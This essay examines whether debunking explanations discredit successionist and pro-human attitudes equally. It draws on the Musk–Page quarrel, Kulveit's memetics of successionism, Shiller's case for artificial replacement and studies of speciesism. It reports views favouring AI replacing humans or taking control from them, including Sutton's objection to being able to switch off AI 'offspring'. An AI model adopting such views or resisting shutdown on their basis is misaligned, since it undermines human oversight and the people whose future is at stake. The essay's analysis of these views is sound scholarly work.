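# Do debunking explanations undermine pro-human and successionist attitudes equally?

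## What are the two attitudes, and what does it mean to debunk one?

Some people think that AI systems should take over the future from humanity, or at least that it would be no great loss if they did. Far more people want the future to stay human. The best-known quarrel between the two sides took place in July 2015 at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, California, between Musk and his old friend Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with two of the guests, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Page called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), meaning someone who favours humans over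 the digital life-forms of the future.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who was also at the party, recalls Page's argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought that life should spread through the galaxy, and that it could only do so in digital form. He also thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. Tegmark took Page's insult, "specieist", to mean someone who treats some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

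Musk's account of the quarrel has grown over the years. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, quotes his widely reported reply, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", which was followed by a ruder sentence about liking humanity. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as Fox Business reported in *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. That date is probably wrong, since Tegmark was there and gives it as July 18, 2015. In April 2026 Musk told the story in court, while suing OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found, for betraying its nonprofit mission. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he testified that Page's insult was the reason OpenAI exists. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that he also testified that he had asked Page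 what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. The only source for that remark is Musk, who was testifying in support of his own lawsuit, whereas Tegmark remembers Page as sure that things would turn out well.

### Successionism

Nine years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) proposed a name for Page's side in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. For lack of a better term, he called the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity "successionism". He meant foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepting that. He guesses from talking to hundreds of colleagues, not from a survey, that more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and maybe as many as 10%.

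Critch's definition includes people who have no opinion about whether succession would be good. A developer who wants to get rich and doesn't much care what happens to humanity afterwards counts as a successionist, and so does one who sees AI systems as humanity's children and thinks children should outlive their parents. Only the second developer believes something that an argument could show to be unjustified. So it is better to define successionism as the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI systems to replace humans, as those who steer the future or as the beings whose lives matter in it.

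A person can hold either half of that definition without the other. The first half, about control, is now called "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand over control to some all-powerful AI, which would decide the direction of our species. (Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just denied that he or the company supports this; Williams doubts the denial.) Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found soon after moving to San Francisco that many people there regard ceding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. One of them, who builds AI at a large company, told her that he wouldn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying, which puts him at the "acceptable" end of the view.

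The other half concerns whose lives and experiences give the world its value. On this view, a universe with only AI systems and no humans could be as good as ours or better. Someone can hold this view and still insist that humans should make the decisions for as long as there are humans. Someone else can think that only human lives matter and want a wise machine to govern the planet because it would look after people. So an explanation of one view need not explain the other. For example, disgust with human politicians might well explain why a person wants an AI in charge, but not why he thinks an AI can have a life worth caring about.

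Page does not fit neatly into either half. He wanted digital minds to be free of human control and digital life to spread. But earlier that evening he had told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring, so his case for digital life apparently did not rest on what it would be like to be a digital mind.

The scope of the term is also disputed. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that it hides a larger group of people in Silicon Valley, who reject a takeover by alien machines but want our biological species to give way to "posthumans" continuous with us, people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. It is hard to say whether an uploaded person is a human descendant or a human replacement, and Page's prediction of a merger raises the same question. Musk, whom Page had called a speciesist, has since blurred the distinction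 too. In October 2026, as Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, and many readers took Musk to be saying that machines should replace us.

### The pro-human attitude

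The pro-human attitude is the wish or judgment that humans and their descendants should continue to exist and to shape the future. This definition covers a wide range of attitudes, and Musk seems to have held at least two of them.

Taken at face value, his reply that he was pro-human and liked humanity expresses only a preference. Someone with that preference wants humans to go on, as she might want her family or her language to go on, but doesn't claim that it would be objectively bad if they didn't.

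Musk makes a more ambitious claim in Isaacson's account of the same quarrel. In a longer extract of the Fox story, carried by Mammoth Times, he calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, which nobody should snuff out. This is a claim about value, and it could be true or false. If consciousness is what matters, conscious machines might preserve it too, so it is an open question whether the claim favours humans. Alexander, similarly, would be more willing to accept AI systems as successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and cared about art, science and philosophy. Some of this may happen without anyone aiming for it. He notes that AI already runs as millions of separate instances, and that a machine with any goal will have some use for physics. An interest in art and music is less assured, and he thinks the kind of AI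 he would be comfortable leaving the future to won't appear by default.

Even with all those conditions met, Alexander finds that some resistance remains, for a different reason. He imagines a fleet of aliens on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander thinks even Page would agree that we should defeat them with a clever trick if we could. He also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. He bases his judgment about the aliens on the right of living people to life, liberty and property.

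A claim about rights rules out less than the other two forms of the attitude do. It rules out killing people and taking what they own, but it gives little reason to object if humans gradually stop having children while machines settle the galaxy. Alexander includes this kind of human decline among the possible endings of his optimistic story. Someone with a plain preference for humans would hate that ending, and someone who thinks humans are uniquely valuable would think it a disaster. A defender of rights could be indifferent to it, as long as nobody was forced.

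A person can therefore think that a world of AI minds would be just as good as ours and also that no one may kill us to bring it about. The two attitudes are not simply negations of each other, so discrediting one does not by itself support the other.

### Explaining a belief away

Page's insult can be read as a first-order argument or as a diagnosis. A first-order argument is about what would be good, as in "You rank silicon below carbon, and the material a mind runs on is no reason to rank it lower." A diagnosis, such as "You think that only because you happen to be human," explains why someone holds a view without addressing what would be good. The pro-human camp makes diagnoses too. For instance, Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, proposes that successionist ideas spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk.

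Diagnoses of this kind are debunking arguments, which try to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. The philosopher Guy Kahane gives their general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). Take a person S, a proposition p that S believes, and some cause X.

- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

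An off-track process is one that does not track the truth: it would produce the belief whether or not the belief was true. Kahane's simplest case is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Most off-track processes are nothing like random, though. He describes a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and who would think so if he did the exact opposite. Her belief is perfectly predictable, and it still carries no information about the son. Self-interest, vanity and pessimism can work on people in the same way. (For values, the epistemic premise also takes for granted that there is some truth, independent of our attitudes, for a belief to track or miss.)

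The argument looks almost too easy in this form, and Kahane thinks many scholars in the humanities and social sciences have abused it. They make a surprising guess about where a view came from, treat the guess as established, and then declare the view discredited. His example is Karl Marx, who reportedly suffered from hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonizing skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Someone has suggested that the disease is the source of Marx's views on alienation, the estrangement of workers from their work and from each other. Even if this is true, Kahane writes, it would be absurd to think that it alone casts any doubt on what Marx said. Marx gave reasons for his views, and a critic has to find flaws in those reasons. Rejecting his theory because of his skin disease commits the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it.

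Still, the coin-flipper's belief is unjustified because of its cause. The coin differs from the skin disease in how fully it explains the belief. Every belief has some irrelevant factor in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against the theory of relativity. For the causal premise to support the argument, the off-track process must exclude anything that does track the truth. So the disease is harmless if it only drew Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe. It is also harmless if it first gave him the belief and then drove him to look for good reasons, and those reasons kept him convinced. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. In post hoc *rationalization*, by contrast, the same motive produced both the belief and the reasons, so the reasons cannot justify the belief.

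Kahane argues that it can matter why Marx endorsed certain reasons, even if they are good ones, because whether someone's belief *is* justified and whether it *could be* justified are separate questions. He adds that some beliefs about value rest on others, but the most basic ones rest on intuition, or how things strike a person on reflection. If an off-track process explains the intuition, the belief may have no other support, and there may be little reason to look for any. Debunking is therefore most damaging to beliefs that people can't defend with further argument, and the quarrel by the fire pit soon reaches such beliefs. Page thought that life should spread through the galaxy, and Musk thought that human consciousness was precious. It is hard to see what argument either could have offered someone who didn't share his intuition.

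The 2026 trial is a more everyday example of the same distinction. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes", and Roytburg notes that Musk by then ran a rival AI company. This is a weak reply to the charge that OpenAI betrayed its mission, because documents and witnesses can settle that charge whatever Musk's motives were. It is a fair reason to be careful with his memory of a private conversation from eleven years earlier, since the jury has little evidence of that conversation besides his testimony.

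A successful debunking argument supplies what philosophers call an undermining defeater, which removes your reason for a belief without giving you evidence that the belief is false. Suppose you read 20 degrees off a thermometer and then learn that its needle has been stuck at 20 for years. You have lost your reason for thinking that the room is at 20 degrees, though it may be exactly 20. A second, working thermometer that showed 14 would instead be direct evidence against your belief. Some philosophers hold that a person may be justified as long as she doesn't know about the faulty process, but Kahane says that on any plausible view she can't carry on as before once someone has pointed it out.

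So debunking never shows that a belief is false. Even if an off-track process explains Musk's conviction that losing humanity would be terrible, the conviction might still be true. Debunking it also doesn't give Page a justification for his own view. Kahane allows only that debunking the belief in p raises the standing of not-p relative to it. He also remarks in passing that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, since one explanation might discredit the belief in p and another the belief in not-p.

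### What "symmetric" can mean

Kahane says only that this can happen. People who call the two camps symmetric may mean only that each can offer a debunking explanation of the other's attitude. That is easy to do, because every belief has causes, some of them are bound to be unflattering, and a moderately inventive opponent will find one.

A stronger claim is that the evidence for the two explanations is equally good. This is an empirical matter, at least for the causal premises, and an explanation that appeals to status-seeking or group loyalty can be a well-tested finding, a mere insult, or something in between. Kahane sets a fairly low standard, since he thinks it might be enough to make an off-track origin significantly more plausible than a truth-tracking one. But one camp's explanation could meet that standard while the other's falls short.

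Even if the explanations were equally well supported, they might not do equal damage, and equal damage is the claim that matters most. Suppose biographers had equally good proof that ambition gave Page his view and that attachment to his own kind gave Musk his. Page's claim that life can cross the galaxy only in digital form would be mostly unaffected, because it is a claim about engineering that anyone can check without asking what Page hoped for. His premise that life *should* cross the galaxy would be much more open to doubt. Musk's claim that consciousness is precious would be open to similar doubt, but his simple liking for humanity might not be undermined at all if it was never meant as a claim about what is true. And where an off-track process explains only part of a conviction, the justification should shrink only in proportion.

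People with either attitude can concede that their opponents have a debunking explanation for it. Whether debunking undermines one attitude more than the other depends on how good the evidence for each explanation is, and on how much of each attitude was based on the process the explanation describes.

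## What explains the wish for AI successors?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit asks why successionist ideas might spread whether or not they are true. (Memetics treats ideas as things that copy themselves from mind to mind and compete for a place there, roughly as genes do in a population.) His explanation is far more detailed than the usual insults. He says in the same post that he considers these ideologies false and dangerous, so he is not a neutral observer. His account supplies the causal premise of a debunking argument, so it matters whether it is true of the people who hold successionist views.

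### Relief from tension

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Errors can come from the outside world, such as unexpected rain, or from conflicts between a person's own beliefs. For example, someone may believe both that he is a good person and that his work could get everyone killed. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance, and an idea that removes it has an advantage over ideas that don't, whether or not it is true. When many people have the same conflict, they try out many ideas on each other, mostly remixes of old ones. The few that relieve the conflict spread, often without anyone having designed them.

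The argument may not need the brain theory. One reader, commenting on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, objected that the conflict is really between a prediction and a desire, since people want to be the hero of the story. The reader also asked how much would be lost by speaking only of motivated reasoning. Probably very little would be lost, because a debunker needs only the familiar point that people tend to believe and repeat what makes them feel better.

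Kulveit lists five sources of tension around AI. The first is the builder's dilemma. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument for AI risk, that humans would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own. They are speeding up the arrival of such minds anyway, which conflicts with the wish almost everyone has to be the hero of their own story. The second is sadness at obsolescence, because people value their agency, relevance and creative achievements, and superior machines would probably undermine all of these. The third is dread of a catastrophe that would leave the future without any value. This is so painful to think about that people have an incentive to play it down or see it as something else. The fourth is the wish to be on the winning side, which makes people feel pressure to embrace whatever looks inevitable. The fifth is faith in progress.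 Technology has mostly made life better for several centuries, and the belief that it always will conflicts with warnings about AI.

The builder's dilemma and the wish to be on the winning side concern self-image and status. Sadness and dread concern comfort, and a person can feel both without caring what others think of him. Faith in progress fits neither category well. It is a generalization from the long and real record of past technology, so someone who relies on it is making an inference from evidence, though perhaps a bad one. That makes it a doubtful example of an off-track process, because the belief would have been different if the record had been different, which isn't true of a belief that a person adopts to feel like a hero.

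Someone who came to see AI as humanity's rightful heir could get rid of all these tensions at once. He could build it and think himself a hero, on the right side of history, with a good future ahead. But Kulveit admits that other beliefs also relieve the tension. Developers tell themselves that it is better if the good guys build AI first, that they have to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't that high. Kulveit calls successionism a less common outcome. So the tension alone can't explain why one developer becomes a successionist while another just decides the risk isn't that high. Something else must make the difference, perhaps temperament, friends, or an argument he found convincing.

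Kulveit argues that the wish for AI successors draws partly on ideas already present in the culture. Some make humanity look less worth saving, such as misanthropy and guilt over what we have done to animals and the environment. Others raise the standing of AI systems. People who grew up admiring the heroes of the civil rights movement are receptive to the charge that defending humanity is a form of bigotry. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and children naturally inherit from their parents. A third group of ideas makes the succession look like destiny. A fourth celebrates power and speed, as in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which borrows from Filippo Marinetti, an Italian Futurist who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Kulveit adds that AI systems have newly begun to spread such ideas themselves, usually in softer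 forms such as talk of partnership between humans and machines.

Some of these ideas appeal to people who don't work on AI and so have no such work to justify. Meilaender, Haught and colleagues discuss Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which argues that radical environmentalists and transhumanists (people who want technology to remake our species) both welcome the end of humanity's reign, though the environmentalists condemn technology and the transhumanists embrace it. This fits Kulveit's claim that successionists recombine existing ideas. It also suggests that the ideas can attract people even without the tensions he lists.

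### What successionists say for themselves

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organizers let her in on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, because the guests knew their view was taboo. Some of the guests worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and others at think tanks that shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

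Faggella's own argument begins with consciousness, which he describes as a flame and perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He sees humanity as the torch that carries it at present. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he thinks we should let it. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that opposable thumbs would not be the "eternal locus of all moral value". In *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, the programme notes to one episode of his podcast, he says that he wants to ask what comes after man and how to create a worthy successor. He apparently regards it as settled that something *should* come after man.

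Faggella's view is surprisingly close to what Musk believes, or believed. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, and Faggella calls consciousness a precious flame. They disagree about whether anything other than a human could carry it, and whether it would matter if humans went extinct in the process. Kulveit's five tensions might explain why someone would want to answer these questions as Faggella does, but they don't help to answer the questions themselves.

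Other guests gave worse reasons. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel over drinks that it would be okay if humans didn't survive at all. AI systems learn from human text, he said, so in some sense the human spirit would live on, and he was fine with that on the cosmic level. This argument is hard to take seriously. Nobody consoles a dying novelist by saying that she will go on living because her books will survive her. The researcher's reason would give Kulveit a good example of one that would persuade only someone already looking for comfort. A biologist at the same table wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would make it through.

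Richard Sutton is a harder case. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward, and won the Turing Award in 2025. In a conversation that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
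2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

These are forecasts, and a person who hated the prospect could accept all of them. Patel accepts them and still wants to steer the outcome. Sutton says that some of the possible successions would be good and some bad, and he treats how we should feel about them as a separate matter. He thinks the universe is passing from an age of replicators, such as plants and people, to an age of design, and that we should be proud of bringing this about. He also thinks humanity's record is not very good, and warns against feeling entitled because we were here first.

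Parts of the interview resemble items on Kulveit's list. Sutton encourages people to "think positively" and says it feels to him like a choice whether to celebrate AI systems as our offspring or be horrified by them. Someone who chooses the happier description because it is happier is doing roughly what Kulveit describes. But Sutton also says that a lot depends on how one feels about change, and that he is open to something different because he thinks the current state of the world is pretty bad. Unlike a wish to feel heroic, this is a judgment about the world, and it gives him some reason for his attitude, though not a very strong one. Patel replies that a Russian in the 1900s who was sick of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer.

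The comparison with children comforts Sutton, but he also uses it as an argument. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison may well be a bad one, since parents don't usually expect their children to kill them. But that objection to his argument would be just as good if the comparison gave him no comfort.

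### A philosopher's case

Kulveit would say he expects this sort of reasoning. Replying to a reader who thought successionists often reason rigorously about the future, he said that ethics and futurism are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He added that "close to zero philosophers" endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that philosophically competent people who look at the reasons see clear mistakes.

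The philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we can do this without giving them our defects, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.

His argument starts from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by ruining the lives of future generations. A large policy, such as continuing to burn coal, changes who meets whom and so which people are born. The people who live in the hotter world would never have existed if we had stopped, so if their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think that burning the coal is wrong. Shiller concludes that we have a duty not to choose a future with less well-being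 when one with more is available, rather than a duty to particular future people. He sees no good way to accept this duty, which forbids lowering future well-being, while permitting us not to raise it. He therefore accepts what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that if we can make future generations much better off with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who they will be.

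Shiller then argues that human lives are far from the best possible lives, and that they use land, energy and materials that could support artificial beings with much better ones. Once we can make such beings, he thinks we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, and the final one having its artificial progeny for company. He doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong, only that accepting extinction would be the good and decent thing to do. If humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, he thinks a few small communities would be enough.

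Shiller's argument is weak in assuming that designing good minds will be comparatively easy, which looks much more doubtful now that people are trying. It also works only if the end of humanity would be a small loss to us. He considers loneliness in the last generation, but many people would count the end of humanity as a large loss even if everyone died comfortably in old age. Shiller replies that he doesn't think their preference for humanity's survival has any weighty justification, and he attributes it to an attachment like those that bias us towards our own sex or race, so his own argument relies partly on debunking.

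None of these is an elementary mistake, though. Shiller says that someone could read the whole paper as a reductio of its assumptions, and he names three ways to resist the argument: artificial minds may be impossible or impossible to recognize, humans may have some value that machines can't replace, or we may owe future generations very little. His argument extends Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child with the best expected life, so he didn't invent the argument to suit AI developers. Savulescu later defended the principle with Guy Kahane, whose account of debunking appears above.

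One paper is consistent with "close to zero philosophers", and Kulveit limits his claim to the forms he discusses. But Shiller uses several of the ideas on Kulveit's list, including AI systems as progeny and the charge of bias towards our own species. He also answers questions that Kulveit says successionists usually avoid, such as whether replacement should go ahead without people's agreement. The number of philosophers who hold a view is also weak evidence when the view is taboo. If few philosophers defend human extinction, the arguments may be bad, or philosophers may not want to be known for defending it.

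Suppose an AI developer felt guilty about his work, looked for something to relieve the guilt, and found Shiller's paper. On Kahane's account, the role of the guilt depends on what keeps him convinced. The guilt only led him to the argument if he would drop the view after finding a flaw in it, but it explains both his belief and his reasons if he would just find another argument. Kulveit guesses that most successionists would do the latter.

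### Did they ever feel the fear?

Kulveit says he will "largely sideline" individual people because he is interested in how an ideology spreads through a population. A debunking argument, however, is about why a particular person believes something, which can differ from why the belief spreads. News of a promising cancer drug may spread because people want it to be true, while an oncologist believes it because she has read the trial. Similarly, successionism could be popular mostly because it is comforting, while some adherents hold it for other reasons.

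One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* agreed with most of the post but objected to a central assumption, that other people's minds work like Kulveit's. Kulveit finds AI risk painful to think about, the commenter wrote, so he supposes that successionists must be relieving the same pain. The commenter thought it more likely that most successionists take it for granted that progress is good, so they never seriously considered the downsides and have no fear or sadness to relieve.

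If that is right, comfort doesn't explain these people's attitude, but someone who welcomes AI successors without ever having thought about what could go wrong still has a badly supported belief. Kulveit recommends sitting with the feeling, going out into nature, and watching for conclusions that make you the hero, but a person who has never thought about the risks needs to hear the arguments.

It is hard to tell which of them is right. The AI researcher on the hotel balcony was cheerful about extinction, and the Wall Street Journal called such people "cheerful apocalyptics". The commenter would say they are cheerful because they were never afraid, while Kulveit could say the belief relieved their fear. To decide, we would have to know how these people felt *before* they became successionists, and Kulveit's post contains no survey or experiment that could tell us. It offers a mechanism and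 a collection of quotations, so the case for its causal premise rests on plausibility.

Some people in the AI industry do feel fear. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that it is "inherently very scary" that we can't fully explain or predict what is happening inside AI systems. Others don't seem to need to be heroes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said calmly, adding that he lives in a bubble and won't meet those people. Neither man endorses succession in these remarks, so they aren't evidence about successionists in particular, but they make it hard to generalize about how AI developers cope.

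A different commenter offered himself as a counterexample. He is sympathetic to succession but doesn't work in AI, so he says he lacks the temptations that Kulveit describes. He argues that if technology keeps giving humans more ways to destroy themselves, they will soon do it, with or without AI. He thinks an advanced AI would at least be good at preserving itself, so the realistic choice is between a future in which some intelligence survives, perhaps with us, and one in which none does. Working outside AI does free him from the builder's dilemma, but that is only one of the five tensions on Kulveit's list, and dread of catastrophe can affect anyone. His argument starts from catastrophe and ends with something surviving it, which is the kind of consolation that Kulveit has in mind, although the argument could also be correct.

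Kulveit makes one testable prediction, that the tension should be stronger the closer a person is socially to the development of advanced AI. This fits an estimate by Teslo, cited by Williams, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control to AI and that the view is even more common inside the AI companies. However, the estimate is informal and concerns only handover. Teslo says replacement doesn't seem to be a common position even in San Francisco, though she has overheard people say they would accept it if something better took our place. Even a good survey that found the same pattern would not establish the cause. Guilt might turn AI developers into successionists, but successionists might also be keener to become AI developers, or people close to the technology might have spent more time on the arguments.

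There are also several rival explanations. In *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, Rensin (2026) draws on Freud's theories of suicide, including the death drive, to argue that we secretly want the machines to destroy us. The interviewee in Vox's *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026) blames loneliness and exhaustion, which have left us unable to put much faith in other people. On a podcast with Sean Illing, Samuel discussed how the vision borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Each explanation might be true of somebody, but they don't fit together well. Kulveit counts dread of catastrophe among the feelings that successionism relieves, whereas Rensin thinks we long for the catastrophe. If loneliness were the main cause, successionism should be common among lonely people everywhere, not only near the AI labs.

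Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that one could write much the same post about AI safety. Kulveit's practical advice is still fairly useful despite the lack of evidence. He hopes that knowing about the pressure will act as a weak antibody, so that anyone drawn to a surprisingly elegant answer, especially one that casts them as enlightened or heroic, will stop and think. Developers can follow this advice without a theory of why other people are successionists, by asking whether they would still find the argument convincing if they worked somewhere else.

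## What explains the preference for a human future?

Successionists also have an explanation for why other people prefer a human future. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, says many AI researchers complain that people are too attached to their own species. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Lanier described a feeling that people can't be trusted on this topic because they have a "reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour people over AI. Lanier added that few people believe this, but those who do are influential. He opposes the view and is passing on what he has heard, so successionists might put it less harshly.

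The mind-virus explanation is the same kind that Kulveit gives for successionism, but it leaves out how favouring people spreads and why it has spread so much further than its rivals. Other writers offer more specific explanations, suggesting that evolution made us loyal to our kin and group, that we like being at the top, that we fear strangers and change, or that we just don't want to be pushed aside. Psychologists have tested some of these ideas, mostly by asking people to choose between humans and animals.

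### Kin and group

*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) mentions the usual evolutionary explanation, that favouring our own species may have helped our ancestors by strengthening bonds between relatives, holding groups together and encouraging people to return favours. A tendency with this origin would have evolved whether or not humans matter more than other beings, so its evolution is a good candidate for an off-track process.

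However, natural selection doesn't generally favor animals that help their species as a whole, and our ancestors' main rivals for food and mates were often other humans. So evolution probably explains loyalty to humanity only indirectly, by explaining a loyalty to family and tribe that people later extended to everyone. They may have extended it partly by reasoning, for instance by noticing that foreigners suffer just as their own relatives do, and that part of the explanation wouldn't be off-track.

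If the preference for humans were simply inborn, young children should have it. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) tested 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults. Participants imagined two sinking boats, one carrying from one to 100 humans and the other from one to 100 dogs or pigs. They could choose which boat to save or say they couldn't decide.

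When the choice was between one human and one dog, 35% of the children saved the human, 28% saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% saved the human and 8% the dog. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults saved the human. (In the paper's abstract, this is "almost all" adults, which overstates the result for dogs.) Children favoured one human over one pig by 57% to 18%, a smaller margin than the adults' 93% to 3%.

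In a second experiment, with 61 children and 64 adults, the researchers asked what a man who always does the right thing would do. The answers were similar to those in the first experiment, so the children weren't just expressing a fondness for dogs. The children also agreed with the adults about how clever and sentient dogs are, but still made different choices.

Wilks and colleagues conclude that a weak preference for humans may be unlearned, but that the strong adult version is probably a socially acquired ideology. This favours a cultural explanation over a purely innate one, and is the best evidence for anything like a mind virus. But it isn't decisive, because some inborn traits, such as beards and wisdom teeth, appear late. The researchers expected the preference to grow between the ages of five and nine but found no significant trend, so most of the change must happen later, at ages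 the study didn't cover.

Children are also exposed to culture, so they may have learned their attitudes from sources such as cartoons, just as adults may have learned theirs from each other. Wilks and colleagues point out that children in cities mostly meet animals as friendly, humanlike characters. In their first experiment, children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans less.

A learned attitude can still be justified. Most of us learned from other people that slavery is wrong, for example. To debunk the adult attitude, someone would have to show that the way adults acquire it has nothing to do with its truth. Wilks and colleagues suggest that adolescents may come to see humans as special when they learn how much adults rely on meat and animal experiments. A belief that people adopt because it excuses these practices would be suspect. But this motive has little bearing on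 a future without humans, because it concerns the use of animals. A similar motive might become relevant if people who depend on AI labour find it convenient to believe that AI systems have no minds.

*Becoming Speciesist* tried to separate loyalty to humans from respect for intelligence. The researchers told 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards, about half of them children, a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then chose whom to save. Put the average choice on a scale from 1, if everyone saved the person, to −1, if everyone saved the monkey:

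| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any human | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.09 | −0.45 |

The first row confirms that adults care about species membership itself, and more than children do. The second is closer to the question of succession because it involves a mind superior to any human one. Here the children leaned towards the monkey and the adults were nearly evenly divided, so adults' loyalty to humans doesn't make them indifferent to everything else.

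The Spanish experiment also poses a problem for discrediting the adult view on the grounds that children don't share it. When one boat held one very clever person and the other held five less clever people, adults tended to save the five, but children had no significant tendency to do so. If a moral view is suspect because it develops late, then so is the view that it is better to save five people than one.

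### A place at the top

The second explanation is that people enjoy their rank. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) describes a model by the psychologists Dhont, Hodson and Leite, in which the beliefs that justify ranking some groups of people above others also justify ranking humans above animals. To test such ideas, Caviola and his colleagues developed a Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." People's scores were stable over four weeks. Those with higher scores also tended to score higher on racism, sexism, homophobia and social dominance orientation, which is support for some groups dominating others.

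This does support the comparison behind Page's insult, at least where animals are concerned. But a correlation like this only shows who favours humans more strongly than other people do, not why nearly everyone favours them to some extent. Most of the adults in the boat experiment saved the human over the dog, and they can't all have been keen on hierarchy. So a liking for hierarchy might explain why some people are especially dismissive of animals without explaining the ordinary preference for humans.

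In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked more directly why people put humans first. In six studies with 2,217 participants, most people favoured humans even over animals with equal or greater mental capacities. Participants also gave some extra weight to individuals with higher capacities, but species membership was the main factor.

This explanation identifies what people care about, not what made them care about it, so it isn't a debunking explanation. Page and Musk disagreed about whether being human is a good reason to save someone, and the explanation doesn't settle that. *Humans first* suggests that the case for putting humans first may be weaker if philosophers consider the factors behind it morally irrelevant. That may be so, but then it is the philosophers' first-order arguments about relevance that weaken the case.

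The result weakens one common defence of the preference, that humans come first because they have richer minds. Someone who gives this reason but still saves the human when the chimpanzee has the richer mind isn't acting on that reason, so it looks like what Kahane calls post hoc rationalization. This matters for Musk's claim that human consciousness is a precious light, since he might feel much the same about humans even if a machine had a richer consciousness.

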